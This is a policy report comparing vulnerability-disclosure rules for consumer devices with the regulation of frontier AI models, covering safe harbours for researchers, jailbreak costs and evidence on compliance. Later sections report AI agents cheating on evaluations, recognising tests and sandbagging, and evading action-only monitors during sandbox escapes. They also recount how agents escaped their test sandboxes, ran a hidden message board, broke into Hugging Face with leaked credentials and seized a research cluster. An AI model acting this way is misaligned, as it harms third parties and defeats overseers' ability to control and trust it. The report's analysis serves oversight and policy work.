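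But a flaw that one criminal group uses quietly can still be useful to others. The Act therefore lets the first national team to receive a notification delay passing it on for good security reasons. In particularly exceptional cases, even ENISA at first receives only general information. These safeguards reduce the risk of a leak but also slow warnings to other countries where people own the same monitor.

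### Software bugs, harmful behaviour and incidents in AI

Outsiders might report a bug in a frontier developer's app that exposes users' conversations, a prompt that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, or an attack that a user has already carried out with the model's help. Most of the rules deal with either ordinary vulnerabilities, such as the bug, or incidents, such as the attack, and the dangerous prompt often fits neither category.

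| Rule | Software bug | Harmful model behaviour | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act (binding) | Disclosure policy from December 2027, where the app counts as a product | Not clearly covered | Severe security incidents: 24 hours |
| EU AI Act (binding) | Adequate cybersecurity | Developer must test, but need not take outside reports | Report without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Secure channel for outside reports | Protection for some evaluators | First report within 2 to 15 days |
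| California's SB 53 (binding) | No disclosure policy required | No duty to take outside reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (binding from January 2027) | No disclosure policy required | No duty to take outside reports | 72 hours |
| UK AI code (voluntary) | Published disclosure policy | Depends on what counts as a vulnerability | Tested plan for handling incidents |

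In provision 6.4 of its AI code, the UK government asks developers to publish a "clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". The government doesn't specify whether the policy should cover prompts that get round a refusal. A developer could reasonably include them, since they defeat a safeguard, or limit the policy to its servers and app. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the businesses that run the model, and those businesses must warn their users. This rule is useful because some model flaws have no patch.

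The incident rules set a high threshold for harm. Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code of Practice gives signatories two days to first report such a disruption, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. In California, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing probably would not have met that condition, but a separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk.

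SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents, and signatories of the EU Code must tell users and other third parties how to report serious incidents. But a researcher who finds a dangerous prompt before anyone has used it has no incident to report. Some developers accept these findings anyway. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for methods that reliably got round its safeguards in high-risk areas. A company that runs such a programme voluntarily can choose which flaws it covers and can close it.

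### A legal safe harbour for researchers

Testing a model's safeguards often looks like misuse. A researcher who sends hundreds of requests for weapon instructions breaks most developers' terms of service and may lose their account. They may also fear a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, would be a promise not to sue people who research in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, would protect these researchers from losing their accounts. For example, a university or another trusted body could approve researchers in advance, or a suspended researcher could appeal and get reasons for the decision.

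Some companies have promised not to sue security researchers, but they have often excluded research on harmful outputs or kept the sole right to decide what counts as good faith. Special access programmes are a weak substitute for broader protection, because the company chooses who gets in and may prefer friendly researchers.

Longpre and colleagues would make protection depend on conduct, so a company could still act against anyone who caused harm or ignored the disclosure rules, including criminals who called themselves researchers. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, where a court can examine what someone did, but less well for account suspensions, where a developer that sees a stranger asking for pathogen instructions has to decide quickly. Approving researchers in advance solves that problem but leaves out hobbyists who find a flaw by accident.

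A company's promise also can't bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its lawyers not to charge people for good-faith security research, but the policy is about security flaws and doesn't clearly cover tests for other problems, such as biased answers. Belgium went further in 2023 with a law that protects people who look for vulnerabilities without permission, if they meet strict conditions such as reporting what they find. Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, merely notifying the authorities doesn't increase anyone's liability, but this protection doesn't extend to any hacking that may have come before the notification.

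The EU Code contains a limited safe harbour. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to a released model and may not retaliate against them for their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately misuse people's data or endanger the public, and must follow the developer's disclosure procedure. The developer can generally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The Code comes closer to the 2024 proposal than the other rules do, but the developer sets the criteria for choosing the evaluators, so someone with only an ordinary account gets no protection.

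### Reporting flaws that affect several models

Legal protection doesn't help much if nobody reads the report. Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a system for handling flaws in general-purpose AI, with three parts:

- Researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. The form would record the model version, the prompts, the harm and how to reproduce it.
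- Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety and discrimination as well as security, with a legal safe harbour.
- A central body would pass reports to everyone affected.

The central body would matter more for AI models than for most devices. A flaw in a baby monitor's own software usually affects only one maker's products, but a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on rival models too. Under the usual process, a researcher might report such a prompt to one developer and never tell the others.

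The form would also help because a model can respond differently each time, so developers learn very little from a screenshot of one bad answer. If a report records that a prompt produced the bad answer in 40 of 100 attempts on a named version, engineers can measure a fix against that rate. Even so, a programme open to every complaint about a chatbot would receive a huge number of trivial ones, and someone would have to pay people to sort them.

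### Does publication help attackers?

There are two good reasons to be more careful about publishing flaws in models than flaws in devices. A criminal who reads about a flaw in a baby monitor may still need some skill to exploit it, while exploiting a flaw in a model may only require copying a paragraph of text. The same text may also work on open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which no developer can update.

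Defenders of disclosure reply that attackers already find and trade such prompts, so secrecy mostly keeps users and other developers from learning about them. The threat of publication also gives a company a reason to act. Researchers can describe a flaw without printing the prompt, though this makes the claim harder for other experts to check.

Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues showed that the ordinary disclosure process can work for a model. They found that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever eventually made it output passages from its training data, including personal contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later.

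The case for publishing after a delay is strong for a leak of that kind, but much weaker for a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a pathogen, because one successful use could do enormous damage and a fix may not hold. The EU Code allows for this difference by letting developers delay publication beyond 30 business days in exceptional cases, for instance if publishing the findings would materially increase a systemic risk.

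### When AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Coordinated disclosure developed when finding a serious flaw took a skilled person days or weeks. AI models now do much of that work. Clubic reported that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Many of these flaws had probably been there for years, so the higher count doesn't mean that software has become worse.

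Fixing flaws is much slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found with its models, many of them through Project Glasswing, its access programme for defenders. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the reports may have been recent, and some fixes may be missing from the ledger, but missing records alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

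A 90-day deadline makes sense for one report, but volunteer maintainers who receive 200 reports in a month can't meet 200 deadlines, and publishing every unfixed flaw on day 90 would mainly help attackers. Worthless reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used file-transfer program curl, ended its paid bug bounty in January 2026 after people flooded it with poor AI-written submissions.

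Owners also have less time to install updates. The average time between a flaw becoming known and its first known exploitation fell from 53 days in one annual reporting period to 25 in the next, and to eight in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security summarised in Presse Augsburg's *BSI-Bericht*. Germany's interior minister, quoted in dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Alltagsgeräte im Visier*, said attackers needed only hours in some cases. The usual 30-day wait before publishing technical details gives much less protection if attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the update itself.

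The surge should put less pressure on the EU's reporting platform than on the people who write fixes. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed fairly steady. That would be some 1,400 of the first 100,000 recorded in 2026, or fewer than five a day worldwide. Maintainers can also use this low share to decide what to fix first, although nobody can be sure in advance which flaws attackers will choose. Finders could help by checking each flaw before reporting it and including a tested patch with the report. Anthropic and other companies that search on this scale have more resources to do that than volunteers have.

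## What evidence is there that the requirements work?

Device makers follow at least some of the rules more often than they did a few years ago, but there is very little direct evidence that their products have become more secure. The best-protected AI models now take experts hours rather than minutes to misuse, while others are still easy to misuse. It is much harder to tell whether either kind of rule has reduced harm. A maker of baby monitors could publish a good policy for receiving reports of flaws and then ignore the reports, and making new monitors secure does not fix the old ones already in people's homes.

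### Do device makers comply?

The longest record concerns the duty to give outsiders a way to report flaws, which anyone can check from a maker's website. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, searched the websites of 491 makers for a disclosure policy on behalf of the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. They took brands from the best-seller lists of retailers around the world. In 2025, 199 makers (40.5%) had a policy, compared with 9.7% of a smaller sample in 2018.

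The share rose from 24.0% in 2023 to 35.6% in 2024, the year the British duty took effect. This was the largest rise in the series, although the 2023 figure was unusually low because the researchers had just added many makers. They also apply a stricter test modelled on British law, which requires a maker to state when it will respond as well as where to send a report. The share passing that test more than doubled in 2024, then rose 6.5 points to 27.7% in 2025. Some of the new policies name the British Act, so the law probably caused at least part of the increase. However, the 27.7% is not a British compliance rate, because some of these makers may not sell in Britain.

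A second check is closer to what shoppers actually buy. Panesar and colleagues looked up the makers of popular devices at large retailers and counted those with any kind of policy:

| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| US | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |
| Continental Europe | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |

At Currys, John Lewis and Argos, every maker in the 2025 sample had a policy. On Amazon's British site only nine of 15 did, so the other six appear to have been breaking one of the law's simplest rules more than a year after it took effect. This gives some support to Which?'s argument that online marketplaces should be responsible for the devices that other traders sell on them.

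Newcomers are less likely to have a policy than established brands. Of the 68 makers that joined the worldwide survey in 2025, only 16 had one. Rates also vary by type of product. Among television makers, 88% had a policy, compared with 33% of companies that mainly make security products and 20% of those in health and fitness.

Makers' own accounts of their compliance are less reliable. *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for Britain's technology department (DSIT), examined compliance just before the law took effect. Researchers tried to survey 394 makers by phone, but only 33 took part, and some refused because they feared the consequences of admitting that they did not comply. Of the 33, 19 (58%) said that they already published a way to report flaws for all their products. When the researchers checked public information for 70 companies, they found evidence of this for only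 24 (34%). The two samples differ, but a gap this large is a good reason to prefer checks by outsiders.

Little public information is available about what British inspectors have found since then. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *New connectable products regime* (2024) reports that the regulator, OPSS, planned a risk-based approach to enforcement. If that means inspecting the most suspicious products first, it is a sensible way to catch offenders, but the results wouldn't show what share of all products fail. For example, if 60 of 100 suspicious products failed, the failure rate among all products could be far lower.

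Most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act do not apply until December 2027, so surveys can only measure preparation. For *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness*, Lawson (2026) surveyed 843 people on behalf of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The respondents came from the foundation's subscribers, partner communities and social media, and included people with no duties under the Act. In early 2026, 66% of them were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the Act, compared with 62% a year earlier. The increase may simply mean that the survey reached a wider audience.

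Manufacturers' answers are more worrying. Only 41% expected to comply by the deadline, while 39% did not know when they would. The Act will require a list of software components for each product, and about a third of manufacturers produced one for all their products. About 200 manufacturers answered. Many already had links to the foundation, so manufacturers in general may be less prepared.

### Do devices become more secure?

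A published policy is weak evidence of security, because the maker also has to act on the reports it receives. HackerOne, which handles reports for other firms, publishes figures on how quickly its clients respond. Panesar and colleagues found that the exercise-bike maker Peloton had met HackerOne's recommended times for only 11% of reports, and the barbecue maker Weber for 33%. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the link no longer worked.

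Better evidence would come from people trying to break into products on sale. In a 2022 study for Which?, cited by DSIT, ethical hackers broke into dozens of devices, including a smart baby monitor. This shows how weak some products were before the law took effect. To measure any improvement, testers would have to repeat the attacks on a comparable set of newer products.

The best argument for the password rule is that it blocks one known form of attack wherever makers follow it. Mirai's list of factory logins won't work on a baby monitor with its own random password. The rule does nothing about other flaws.

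The case for making companies publish support dates is much weaker. A date helps only if buyers look for it and choose a product with longer support. DSIT could not establish whether 34 of the 70 companies in its desk research had published support dates.

### How developers' testing compares with the EU Code

For frontier models, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers, using public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026. The institute selected one flagship model from each and set the developer's testing beside the EU's voluntary Code of Practice:

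| What the Code asks for | What developers disclosed |
|---|---|
| Thorough efforts to draw out a model's full abilities | Five described at least some methods; DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral described none |
| Tests by qualified outsiders | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta named their testers; the other five disclosed no such tests of these models |
| Adequate time, with 20 business days as a guide | The longest continuous access for outsiders at OpenAI and Google DeepMind was two to three weeks |

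None of the nine disclosed an independent review of its own safety tests. Such a review would check whether the developer had run its tests properly and drawn fair conclusions from them, which separate outside tests don't do. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly outside audits from 2028, but these would check whether a developer had met its obligations under its safety framework.

The nine also reported no controlled trials of whether their flagship models make people better at causing harm. The Code mentions such trials only as one possible method. Anthropic had run such trials on an earlier model, Opus 4.6, so the result partly depends on which model the institute chose.

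Practice has improved in some respects and worsened in others since the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 edition. Meta, which had disclosed no outside testing, now lists eight organisations. Google DeepMind has started naming its testers, but the longest access it gave them, previously three to five weeks, is now two to three weeks. Z.ai had reported outside tests for an earlier model but said it commissioned none for its newest.

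A developer that discloses nothing publicly may still have complied with the Code, because signatories send their model reports to the AI Office. Mistral, for example, is a signatory but may have qualified for the exemption for models that are no more dangerous than existing ones. The institute's letter grades (no developer got more than a C+ overall) deserve more caution than its record of who tested what, because the institute is also a campaign group.

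Compliance can also look good because developers have weakened their promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approach certain danger levels. This matters most under California's SB 53, which holds developers to their own frameworks, so a developer could comply perfectly while promising less each year.

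### Are safeguards getting stronger?

The strongest safeguards have improved a great deal. The first *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, published in December 2025, compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the later model's, about 40 times as long. But the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Progress was also much slower outside biology, and some recent models still failed against simple, widely known methods.

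The 40-fold increase comes from only two models, in one of the best-defended subjects, so it doesn't describe the whole industry. It also may not last, because in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique for defeating the best-protected systems, which could reduce the human effort involved.

More capable models did not automatically have stronger safeguards. The strength of the safeguards depended mainly on how much effort the developer had put into them, so a legal requirement could plausibly improve them by making developers put in more.

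*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, shows that the strength of models' safeguards still varies widely. In July, FAR.AI's researchers estimated what an attacker using their tools would have to spend to find a reliable way past each of four models' safeguards. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no reliable way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with those tools would cost more than $14,000. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that someone has since got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, so a model that withstands one set of attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

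All four developers had signed the Code's safety chapter, but the cost of defeating their safeguards varied more than a hundredfold, so signing doesn't guarantee a common level of protection. Some of that variation may be consistent with the Code, because it calls for stronger safeguards on more dangerous models and the four developers' models differ in their abilities. The Commission also couldn't punish breaches until August, a few days after FAR.AI published its results.

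An attacker who fails against one model can try another, so the public's protection depends largely on whichever highly capable model has the weakest safeguards. Strong safeguards on the leading models mainly delay misuse until less protected models become as capable. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

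### Has testing changed a release?

The clearest case is Anthropic's Mythos. Because of what the company found before any general release, it at first gave the model only to selected partners. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. Some runs cost under $50.

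Testing has also led developers to strengthen safeguards before release. In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models because, after testing, it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons of mass destruction. FAR.AI mentions that an unnamed developer delayed a launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards.

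These cases show that test results can affect what a company does, but not that a legal requirement to test would have the same effect. Anthropic made the Opus 4 decision under its own policy, before the EU's duties for frontier models or California's law applied. Both were in force by the time of Mythos, but the company might well have made the same choice without them. Developers that take test results seriously may also be the ones that would test voluntarily. A fair assessment of these laws would have to include developers that started testing, or delayed a launch, only because of them.

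Public cases are also a biased sample. A company may fix a problem quietly before launch or drop a model without explaining why, and it has little reason to reveal that it ignored a warning. Fable 5's suspension in June isn't an example, because the government acted after the model's release.

### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

One common way to estimate a law's effect is to compare the change in a place that has the law with the change in a place that doesn't. Applied to the retailer figures above, with the United States as the comparison, the calculation in percentage points is

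(86.4 − 73.3) − (77.8 − 45.3) = 13.1 − 32.5 = −19.4

This comparison is almost certainly misleading, because it implies that the British law reduced the share of makers with a disclosure policy by 19 points. Many makers sell the same products in both countries, so a policy written for British law also raises the American figure. British retailers started from a higher level and had less room to improve. Panesar and colleagues also limited each retailer to 15 makers in 2025, after counting up to 29 at one American retailer the year before, and the most popular brands may be more likely to have policies. The United States is therefore not a proper control group, and it would be hard to find a better one in a global market.

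The British duties, the EU's radio security rules, Australian duties similar to Britain's and the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty also took effect close together, between April 2024 and September 2026. A maker that improved its products in 2025 might have been obeying one law, preparing for another or responding to a large customer.

Harm is even harder to measure, because many attacks go unnoticed and better reporting can make the problem appear to grow. Suppose attacks fall from 1,000 to 800 a year while the share reported rises from 10% to 30%. Reports would increase from 100 to 240. Better detection can likewise raise counts of newly found flaws. Lawson reports that flaws published for a large group of open-source projects rose by 394% in a year, and suggests that AI tools, better scanning and checks prompted by the Act could all have contributed.

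For frontier models, the worst harms are too rare for statistics to help much. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be 90%. If regulation halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be almost equally likely with or without the regulation, and would provide very little evidence about whether it worked.

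Governments could get much better evidence about devices fairly cheaply. A regulator could buy a random sample of baby monitors before December 2027 and another sample a year or two later, and have the same laboratory attack both sets in the same way. This wouldn't completely separate the law's effect from that of other changes, but it would show whether products had become harder to break into.

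### What do the rules cost, and who pays?

When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost up to about €29 billion, or about 2% of the market's €1,485 billion turnover. Spread evenly, that would be €2 on a €100 baby monitor. The Commission expected the Act to save companies €180 billion to €290 billion a year by reducing security incidents. Even a fifth of the lower figure would cover the costs within a year. But the savings depend on the Commission's advance estimate of how many incidents the Act would prevent, and there is still no good evidence of that effect.

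In Lawson's survey, 40% of manufacturers planned to pass on some of the cost of compliance, and those who had decided on prices expected an average increase of 4%. Lawson also cites an estimate, based on a separate 2025 survey, that the average organisation spends $258,000 per software release maintaining private copies of open-source programs. Companies already maintained these copies for other reasons, so this isn't a cost of the Act, though the Act may make the copies harder to manage.

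Small makers will probably pay more per unit. If testing and documentation for a baby monitor cost €50,000, a company that sells 5,000 units has to recover €10 on each, while one that sells 500,000 has to recover 10 cents. Lawson found that 47% of small and medium-sized manufacturers planned to raise prices, and about one in nine expected a rise of more than 15%. Only 54 such companies answered, so these figures are rough, but they are consistent with a cost that is no lower for smaller companies. The Act's simplified paperwork for small firms reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

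British makers complained mostly about administration. DSIT reports that they generally found the security requirements straightforward, apart from stating a support period. They were less sure which products the law covered and what the statement of compliance had to contain, and about two-thirds of those asked had taken legal advice. They also warned that they might have to scrap unsold stock, because the law applied to products already in warehouses and shops. Clearer guidance and a longer transition could avoid much of this cost without weakening any security requirement.

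With AI models, the heaviest duties fall on a few very large companies, so the burden on small firms is a less serious objection. But the tests themselves can cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its test systems. The institute also found that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers also have to spend time checking how a model got its score.

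The case for a rule depends on how much it costs and how directly it addresses a known danger. Unique passwords cost very little and stop an attack that has already happened on a huge scale, so the lack of a controlled study is a weak argument against requiring them. The full Cyber Resilience Act costs more, especially for small makers, and its benefits are less certain, so the EU should measure the results. For frontier models, a few weeks of testing is a small burden compared with the harm a dangerous release could do, but testing can prevent that harm only if the developer is prepared to delay or restrict the model when the results are bad.

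## Where does the comparison between devices and AI models fail?

A frontier model runs on ordinary servers behind a login page, and its developer can protect these much as the maker of a baby monitor protects its cloud service. The comparison is much weaker for the model itself.

Even a very unusual AI incident can involve a lot of ordinary software. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a security test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, another company's program that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test machines. OpenAI (2026) reported the flaws to that company, in line with coordinated disclosure practice. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff made familiar repairs by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the stolen credentials. Legislators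 could copy the device rules on disclosure policies, component lists and security updates almost unchanged for a developer's app and servers.

### A secure product can still be dangerous

Device rules mostly protect a product and its owner from attackers. For example, a laboratory checks whether a stranger could watch a baby monitor's video. Much AI testing is about the harm a model could do to other people while working exactly as its user wants, so a model with no security flaws could still fail.

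The cameras hijacked by the Mirai malware harmed strangers only because of a flaw that a maker can remove without making the camera less useful. Removing a model's dangerous skills can make it less useful, because they are often the same skills that people use it for.

When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, its staff first sent the attacker's commands to commercial frontier models for analysis, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

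One could instead treat a model's safeguards as its lock, and any prompt that defeats them as a vulnerability. This works well for testing safeguards but doesn't establish how strong they need to be, which depends on what the model could do without them. Rules for models therefore need to require tests of dangerous abilities, which the device laws don't, and the results should determine how strong the safeguards must be. The rules should also let verified defenders get fuller access before an emergency. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme only after the attack.

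### A tendency is harder to remove than a bug

If changing one digit in a web address opens another family's video, an engineer can find the missing check in the code, add it and repeat the request to confirm the fix. An AI model's weights jointly produce every answer, so engineers have no equivalent line of code to correct. Retraining usually makes an unwanted behaviour rarer, and engineers can only estimate how often it still happens.

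The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave to five models. All five sometimes broke the rules unprompted. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and the true rates may be higher because an automated monitor counted the violations. AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability, and concluded that training methods made a substantial difference. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but even if one cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 12.6% to a hundredth of that, agents doing a million tasks a day would still break the rules about 1,260 times a day, assuming the same rate applied in ordinary use.

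Programmers still make mistakes that cause buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold. The Morris worm, a program that crashed thousands of computers in 1988, spread partly through one. But programmers can fix each overflow they find and confirm that it is gone, and some newer programming languages prevent most of them. Nobody has a comparable fix for prompts that get around a model's refusals.

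A rule against "known exploitable vulnerabilities", like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act, would work badly for AI models' safeguards. Taken literally, it would keep most frontier models off the market. A more practical rule would set a maximum failure rate for a specified test and require barriers outside the model, such as filters and limited permissions, so that one failure does little damage.

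### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because test prompts often differ from real ones, and it may then behave differently during them. A baby monitor behaves the same in a laboratory as in a nursery unless its maker has cheated. Volkswagen cheated by programming diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them, but its engineers wrote that code deliberately, and investigators could look for it.

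AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem.

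The 96% measures only whether models suspected a test, not whether they behaved better because of it. But Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has seen models recognise a test and change their behaviour in some scenarios. Anthropic also warned that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

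Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) presents AISI's methods for testing models' behaviour. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026*, models could distinguish AISI's simulated coding sessions from real ones only about as well as by guessing. This removes clues in the setting, but the task can still reveal that it is a test, because few real users leave a model alone with an easy chance to sabotage their work.

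Bad behaviour in a test is still informative if the model suspects a test, though clean results lose much more of their value. AISI had its own incident in July, when Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A developer therefore can't dismiss a bad result by saying that the model thought the situation was simulated.

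Monitoring a model in real use avoids some of this problem, but AISI finds that monitoring is getting harder too. In its most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off a monitor that could see only the model's actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

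EU officials can keep their test questions secret from a developer, but a model may recognise a test it has never seen. Developers should have to report how often their models appeared to suspect a test, and regulators should give clean results less weight when this happened often. Regulators should also ask for several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. Monitoring during use may still catch a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test.

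### How a test became a break-in

Device laws apply mainly from the point of sale, because a prototype on an engineer's bench can hurt very few people. But the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May.

OpenAI was training several research models as agents, programs that carry out many steps without human direction. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and many were not supposed to use the internet or communicate with each other. On 12 May, one left a note in a program called Artifactory, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents began using Artifactory as a message board, and on 26 May one found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team noticed both the messaging and the internet access in late May. In early July,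 heavy use by the agents crashed Artifactory, but the leaders handling the problem didn't know how significant the message board was. Staff rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the security tests.

One of these tests was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them with reduced safeguards. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. By 8 July, agents stuck on these tasks had set up a new message board.

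The AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a general way to work out the hidden codes without doing the tasks. But after reading about ExploitGym online, they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each code. Many kept looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI's version didn't make.

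On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. Over the next few days, agents broke into the company's servers, most often to learn how the scoring worked. About 1,200 agents used the board that week and 700 joined the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and the internal model for most of the rest. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation and paused, but treated a message from another agent as permission to continue. Some other agents refused to take part.

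Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. It announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off only on 19 July, the day agents also gained full control of one of its research clusters. The company connected this to the Hugging Face attack the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July.

The damage was limited. The agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the tests, according to a later Hugging Face account quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's chief executive said that OpenAI had "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

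OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already used such monitors on much of its other work, but not on these tests. The company made the estimate with hindsight, and METR and Redwood did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI also left the warning signs from May out of its first public account in July, which is a good reason to give outside investigators a wider remit.

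Other testers had similar accidents. Anthropic found Claude's three break-ins when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to The Indian Express. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in AISI's incident, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent used fake identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and knows of no resulting harm.

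Schneier compares the OpenAI incident to the Morris worm, which also began as an experiment, and asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI. He is right that dangerous software can escape before anyone sells it. But Morris wrote his program to spread between computers, while nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A law that depended on the developer's intent would therefore miss much of the problem.

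Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that AISI's incident shows why governments need to test models. It is better to discover such behaviour in a test than after release, but the people and companies the agents attacked hadn't agreed to take part. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A rule based on this conclusion would apply from the first risky training run. It would allow internet access only where the tester can justify it, and require live monitoring and a named person who can stop the run.

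### Unreleased models at work

Developers also use unreleased models for their own work. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, based on disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Agents at these companies write and run code with little supervision and can access live systems, perhaps including those that train and test later models.

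Checks on the internal use of AI models often come late, so an engineer may already have accepted a model's code by the time a warning appears. OpenAI used another model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but only around 30 minutes afterwards. At Anthropic, automated checks filtered the activity and people read roughly thirty summaries a week. Staff can also receive a new model before the company has finished testing it or adapted its monitors to it.

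The device equivalent would be letting employees take prototype baby monitors home. A faulty prototype affects a few households, but a faulty agent could write flawed tests that later models pass.
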